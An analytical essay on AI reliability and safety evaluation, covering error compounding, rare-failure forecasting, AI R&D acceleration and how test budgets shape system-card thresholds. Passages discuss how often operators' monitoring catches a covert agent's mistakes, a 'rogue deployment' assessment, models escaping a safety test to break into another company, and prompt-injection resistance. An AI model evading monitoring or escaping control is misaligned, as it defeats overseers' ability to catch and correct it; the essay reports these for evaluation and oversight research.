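An attacker who scans thousands of companies can ignore nearly all of the failures. Other dangers depend on how often AI systems fail and whether anyone notices. An AI system acting secretly against the company that runs it could be caught and stopped after one visible mistake. Accidents happen because a system is unreliable, so its best result in many attempts doesn't show how likely they are. Automated AI research is a mixed case because researchers can rerun code with little effort but can't easily check whether an idea was worth pursuing.

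### Thirty steps without a visible mistake

If a plan has 30 steps and a single mistake ends it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan 74% of the time (0.99^30). At 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time. This is Ord's constant failure rate applied to steps instead of minutes, and it seems to rule out long plans for any agent that regularly makes mistakes.

But the calculation treats every mistake as final. An agent that mistypes a command can usually read the error message and correct it. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps make the plan fail.

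| Mistakes per step | Number of steps | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 5% | 30 | 21% | 47% | 86% |
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 5% | 300 | 0% | 0.05% | 22% |

AISI's hacking tests suggest that recovering from mistakes matters a great deal. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs. Without recovery, that would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step, and each step can involve many commands. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, in runs that typically lasted more than 15 hours, is also hard to explain without recovery. But nobody was watching those networks, so a mistake only delayed the agent.

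An agent's ability to fix its mistakes helps it less when people are monitoring it, because they may shut it down as soon as they see one. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs 90% of those mistakes has an 86% chance of finishing 30 steps if no one is watching. If its operators spot one mistake in five as it happens and shut the agent down, that chance falls to 66%. If they spot half, it falls to 43%. The argument from accumulating errors is therefore much stronger for a closely monitored agent than for one working unobserved.

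Extra attempts may also help an AI system less than they help a criminal, because operators who catch one copy of a model can shut down or retrain every copy. This protection works only if operators recognise failed attempts and act on them. A developer therefore needs to know how often a single run succeeds and what share of failed runs its monitoring catches, and a pass@k score from a test without monitoring provides neither figure.

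METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that these agents could set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without anyone's knowledge, and that they might have a motive for doing so. This does not settle whether agents could keep one running unnoticed for weeks, which would take many more steps.

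### One fault in a million uses

If an AI system has a serious fault in one use per million and people use it 100 million times a day, about 100 serious faults will occur each day. A test with 1,000 runs has only a 0.1% chance of producing one, and a 95% chance requires about three million runs.

Other industries set much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An AI system that scores 99.9999% has one fault per million uses. If each use lasts five minutes, that is about 12,000 faults per billion hours. Most faults in an AI system are nowhere near as serious as a plane crash, but the comparison shows that even this score allows many faults at this scale.

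Better reliability does not always mean fewer accidents. Suppose developers cut the accident rate from one in a million uses to one in five million, while daily use grows from 100 million to a billion. Accidents then double from 100 to 200 a day. Whether society is worse off depends on what the AI system replaced. If people doing the same work would have caused 500 accidents a day, the change is an improvement.

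Reliability can also lead people to stop checking. Suppose a system originally produces 100 faults a day and reviewers catch 90, so 10 do harm. If the company cuts the faults to 20 a day and then drops the review, all 20 do harm.

Failures that average 100 a day can also come in large clusters. Many customers use the same model, so a bad update could cause thousands of failures in one afternoon.

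### Forecasting failures that a test has not seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate these risks from small tests. A test normally records one answer per query, so a query that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe. They instead measure each query's chance of producing a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They either sample many answers or use the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer.

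Much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce a dangerous answer, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The method forecasts how extreme they will be, and it can do so even when the test produces no dangerous answers. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance.

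In mathematical terms, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants. In the example, b is about 0.3. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular set of queries will follow it.

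The main experiment used automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to older Claude models to forecast the highest probability in a large set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all combinations of test and deployment size.

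The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so many of these errors would have made little practical difference. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

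A smaller experiment was more realistic because it sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were right 75% of the time about when the worst query would produce that information in more than half of its answers.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

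The forecasting experiments extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million daily uses is a factor of 100,000, so the accuracy figures may not hold at that scale. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses. For agents, measuring each task's failure rate could take hundreds of long runs. Developers can therefore use the forecasts more reliably as a warning not to trust a test that found no failures than as a precise accident rate.

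### AI research, where some work is easy to retry

An agent trying to speed up a training program can run a new version, time it and throw it away if it is slower. Much of the daily work in AI research is similar, because failed attempts harm nobody and a computer can check the results.

Retries still produce false discoveries when the test is noisy. With as much noise as in the KTH coding runs, the best of 1,000 worthless changes would look about five points better than average by luck. Repeating the test on the most promising changes would expose most of these mistakes. It is much harder to check whether an idea that works on a small model will also work on a large one, because a large training run costs too much to repeat many times.

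Choosing what to work on is even harder to check. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but developers can't easily use it to train models for such work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

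The 88% figure doesn't show that the speed-up was small, because steering an agent for ten minutes may replace a day of programming, and the change would still count among the 88%. Programmers would work only 1.14 times as fast if the other 12% of changes now took no time and the rest took as long as before. A better reason to doubt a large speed-up is that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

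DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression six weeks later. He told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts may be compatible, because the October report was about Argon and the interview also covered three later models. But an executive's explanation of recent success is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

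### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and they compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

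| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the higher figure could be more accurate.

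METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

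A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline already includes the first year of these models, so they alone can't explain why Anthropic then progressed faster, but a later improvement of the same kind could.

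Public data are consistent with that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, but only Anthropic and its chosen reviewers can examine those models.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

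Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Her argument starts from METR's estimate, though she did not work on that assessment. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

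Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumes, tripling the pace without more computing takes nine times as much work. She estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and algorithms previously supplied half of it, the same method gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 times. The argument also shows how strongly computing limits research, since doubling the pace requires a tenfold gain in labour.

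Direct measurements of programmers give much smaller figures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a METR experiment that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) considers its result a likely lower bound, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times on average.

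Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, he uses standard economic models to conclude that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before. There is reason to doubt this, because METR's own study of code review found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

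### The dispute over what follows

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Better models have to become useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. They expect unreliable products to slow adoption in jobs where mistakes do serious damage, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

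Their argument requires that failed attempts do real damage and that people are still needed to check the work. ThinkingBox supports both assumptions for business records. The best model succeeded in all 20 runs on fewer than half of the tasks, and most failures looked like finished work. Rabanser and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, although the newest models in ThinkingBox have made larger gains.

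The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario of rapid self-improvement, expects much faster change. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argued that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

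Several extrapolations give similar dates. If recent progress continues, research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, would reach the required level in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated suggest late 2027, and the speed-ups its staff report suggest mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when its runs must match METR's estimate.

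These forecasts assume that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to research taste. They also assume that experiments can separate good ideas from bad ones fast enough for many attempts to make up for weak judgement. METR's estimate supports the first assumption better than the second, because much of its published evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The forecasts also depend heavily on that one estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what you get by attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. The same calculation with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. This mismatch could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. Lifland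 and colleagues mostly revised their forecasts, which is reasonable if the redacted evidence is as strong as METR suggests, but readers can't check that.

The two camps could both be largely right. A laboratory might automate most of its research while banks still have people check every refund. They conflict more directly over whether AI will soon be able to do nearly all office work. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all of it will arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that success on tests would not establish that AI can do this work.

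The best way to tell whether research judgement will hold AI back is to look at tasks that computers can't grade. If models remain poor at these tasks, people will still be the bottleneck in research even as coding gets faster. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. But METR judged that the best AI-designed evaluations had gone from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year. Another year of improvement at that rate would seriously weaken the case that research judgement will hold AI back.

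## How test conditions enter safety decisions

Developers have to make release decisions before anyone settles these disputes. For most major models, they publish a system card, a document that describes their tests and safeguards.

The largest developers have also written policies that connect test results to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat, such as someone with basic scientific training making a known biological weapon. OpenAI then sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need to make that threat significantly worse. Staff choose tests that stand in for this ability and set a cut-off score for each in advance. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs the scores and any other evidence, and recommends what to do.

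Each kind of threat has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. The cut-offs for test scores help the group judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but they don't settle the question. If every score is below its cut-off, though, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action.

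### A scoring rule that changed a result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a scoring choice can move a model across a cut-off. OpenAI used four tests of practical biology knowledge to decide whether to classify Astra as High. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct.

| What the test covers | Cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
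|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two cut-offs on its ordinary scores and three on its adjusted scores, which count refusals as correct. The difference comes from the third test, where its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. The adjustment is generous, but Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered (86%), and it would still have passed the 80% cut-off if it had done equally well on the other 16.

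Adjusting for refusals makes sense here because a determined user may get around them. OpenAI treated Astra as High but noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

### How attempts and time limits can do the same

The number of attempts can matter as much as the treatment of refusals. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks run by Irregular, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If a developer had set a cut-off of 75%, Astra would have exceeded it on the first measure but not on the second.

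Time limits matter especially when a developer judges a new model by comparing it with an older one, because a short test can hide a difference that a longer test would show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on such a comparison, stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that on two tests of exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 was close to the stronger Claude Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind with a six-hour budget.

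Here the short test makes the weaker model look almost as dangerous as the stronger one, which is a fairly safe mistake. It would be worse to overlook a more dangerous new model because it matches its predecessor at two hours and pulls ahead only by six. This could happen, since AISI has found that newer models generally gain more from larger budgets. An overall comparison can also hide differences on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a model that is weaker overall may still be better at a particular dangerous task.

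### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI describes some of Astra's test conditions in detail and leaves out others. The table covers three hacking tests and two tests of AI research. "Not stated" means the test's written description doesn't give the information.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | Five, pooled | Not stated | Each of 16 stages of an attack |
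| ExploitGym: 869 known software flaws | Not stated | A token limit of unstated size, with no time limit | A working attack through the intended flaw |
| SRE-Bench: 262 programs to analyse without their source code | Four | Not stated | Meeting all six objectives |
| Research debugging: 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Not stated | Not stated | Finding and resolving the bug |
| PostTrainBench Lite: improving a small model in 12 settings | Not stated | Five hours on one advanced chip | Share of the gap closed to a professionally tuned model |

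ExploitBench pools partial progress from different attempts. If two attempts each complete six stages and have four in common, the agent gets credit for eight. A single attempt that runs the attacker's own code on the target earns full marks for that flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can do at least once, but Astra's score of 100% doesn't show whether one attempt in five succeeded or all did.

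OpenAI suspects that the score is also inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 39.0% on this version for Astra and 11.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The change of tasks lowered Astra's score by 61 points, a far larger effect than that of most budget changes described so far.

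Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes ExploitGym, so in principle readers can compare its models with OpenAI's. noze gives scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. But OpenAI limited tokens, not time, while the Opus 5 results that Mowshowitz describes had time limits. Unless one tester ran all the models under the same limit, part of the gap may come from the test conditions.

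Even a stated limit can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally described one test as having "a 1M token limit". Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the first version could have assumed that the model would do better with more tokens, when the test had not limited them.

### Rules about drawing out a model's full ability

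Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability. OpenAI's framework requires tests to approximate what the adversary in each threat scenario could get out of the model. Under the framework, testers should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving after the test.

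Developers can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they should minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, and draw out as much capability in tests as realistic attackers could. The settings it mentions adjusting include how much computation the model uses during the test.

Neither document fixes a number of attempts or tokens, which is sensible because any number would quickly go out of date. But a developer can follow the rule in good faith and still choose a budget that is too small. OpenAI sells a "Pro" setting that uses extra computing in parallel on each request, and 4o4 AI reports that the GPT-5.5 system card describes separate tests of that setting only "in certain cases". A customer could therefore have more computing per question than most of the safety tests allowed. OpenAI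 limits the separate tests to cases where the setting could materially affect the risk, but those cases are hard to identify without testing.

A two-hour test could have missed three successful attacks by Astra. OpenAI's experts gave the model its highest effort setting, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break into widely used software without any hints. It took 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, Astra also gained privileges on an operating system that it should not have had.

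### From the same evidence to different judgements

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the break-in didn't count as the higher Critical level, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

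Both readings are defensible. A model reaches the framework's Critical level if it can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. One real break-in is strong evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't show that the model can break into many systems.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The September system card concluded that Astra had reached that level. The evidence was still mixed, since Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which seems right when missing a danger would do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

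### When a model stays below the line

Readers of a system card should check the test conditions most carefully when the developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, because more time or another attempt might turn a failure into a success.

OpenAI assessed Astra's ability to speed up AI research against its High threshold, which is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78.05% in the research debugging test, which matches 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its cut-off but doesn't give the cut-off in its description.

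Each of the 41 bugs is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the score's 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Extra attempts could also raise the score substantially. If each of the nine unsolved bugs had a 30% chance of being solved on each further try, three more tries would solve about six of them on average, raising the score to about 93%. Counting retries is reasonable for this kind of work because a researcher can often rerun the experiment to see whether a fix worked.

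The other research tests also differ in their conditions. PostTrainBench Lite allows half the time of the full version, which can understate what an agent is able to do. MLE-Bench Revised, a set of data-science competitions, can overstate it by letting an agent see its score on the hidden test data up to three times.

Outside checks would help most with self-improvement, but the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that this was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. The self-improvement section of Astra's card also describes only OpenAI's own tests.

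### Which budget should be the default

The case for testing with large budgets is that attackers can improve on whatever the testers tried. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* argues that testers should consider how much an adversary could cheaply add, with an example that uses about $36 of computing. Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers should revise their safety frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use.

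McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets are a better guide to what most people can do with a model than results at high budgets. If a model needs 64 helper agents and 41 hours to attack a browser, its success doesn't mean that a teenager with an ordinary subscription could do the same.

Cost is the main practical objection. Five runs on each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges would cost about $43,000 at roughly $10 per run, the cost of AISI's short hacking exercises, or about $730,000 at $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network. A leading developer could easily afford either, but most university groups could not afford the second. Time is also short. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers report that they get far less time with models before release than they used to.

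The test budget should depend on the threat, whether that is a well-funded attacker or an accident in ordinary use. Developers are best placed to pay for the most expensive tests. Outside evaluators could then repeat a random sample of those tests, which would cost much less than repeating them all and would still expose a developer that had tested carelessly.

Safeguards need repeated tests too, because an attacker can keep trying to get past them. In some tests of attempts to talk Astra into giving harmful help, OpenAI counts a success only if the model resists every attack in a series, which applies pass^k to defence. A single-attack average can be misleading. On one test of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attacks were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%,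 which still leaves about a one-in-five chance that at least one attack succeeds.

### Estimating expensive results from cheaper runs

Testers could avoid most of the cost of a large budget if they could predict its result from a small one. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti proposes that safety tests make this prediction, because a model that seems safe under a tight limit may be unsafe when an attacker uses a larger budget. The obvious method is to plot success against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale and extend the line.

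AISI's results show that projecting from smaller token budgets can overestimate or underestimate what models do with larger ones. Software scores probably rose by about 13 points between one and ten million tokens. Extending that trend would predict a gain of nearly four points on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 and 30 million tokens, but the actual gain was 0.3 points. No model finished the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a projection based on completed attacks at ten million would have predicted that none ever would.

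Measuring partial progress gives an earlier warning in the second case, since agents were completing more of the 32 steps long before any finished them all. The first problem is harder to fix because nobody knows in advance where a curve will flatten. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined, so extending a straight line far beyond the measured range is unreliable.

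AISI is developing better forecasts but still lists the problem as an open question. Meanwhile, testers can at least check whether their budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in budget, which is about 0.3 points per doubling. AISI hopes to use a similar check to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model solve new tasks.

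The reasons runs ended are also informative. In AISI's tests with feedback, 39% of failed Terminal-Bench runs had used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% had, and nearly all failed runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Testers already have this information, so reporting it would take almost no extra work.

### A minimum report for a capability claim

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success over a range of budgets, state their choices about attempts and feedback, and compare models at matched budgets. A report for people who depend on the system should also include pass^k, the selection method, the cost and any human help. The table applies these recommendations to Astra's result on SRE-Bench. The single-run score comes from noze, and everything else comes from OpenAI's system card or is calculated from it.

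| What to report | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Tasks and agent | 262 versions of 19 private programs; scaffold not described |
| Success at different budgets | Limit not stated; about a quarter of the output tokens GPT-5.6 Sol used over four runs |
| Average single run (pass@1) | 88.0% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 99.2% |
| Success in all four (pass^4) | Not stated; between 54% and 84% |
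| Who selected the answer | The benchmark's own checks |
| Number of runs | Four per task, or 1,048 in total |
| Uncertainty in pass@1 | Not stated; up to about 4 points either way, or 15 if versions of the same program succeed or fail together |
| Failed runs that hit the limit | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated in money |
| Human help | None described |

The range for pass^4 assumes that the 88.0% is the average of the same four runs. On that assumption, Astra failed 12% of its attempts, but it failed only 0.8% of the tasks all four times. If its other failures fell one to a task, it solved 54% of the tasks in all four runs, and if they fell three to a task, it solved 84%.

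The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.9% on a single run and 68.7% within four, gives a range of 18% to 52%. Astra is therefore at least slightly more consistent than Sol, because the bottom of its range, 54%, is above the top of Sol's. But a security team that wants to rely on one run of Astra would need to know whether its pass^4 is closer to 54% or 84%, and OpenAI could calculate that from the runs it has already made.
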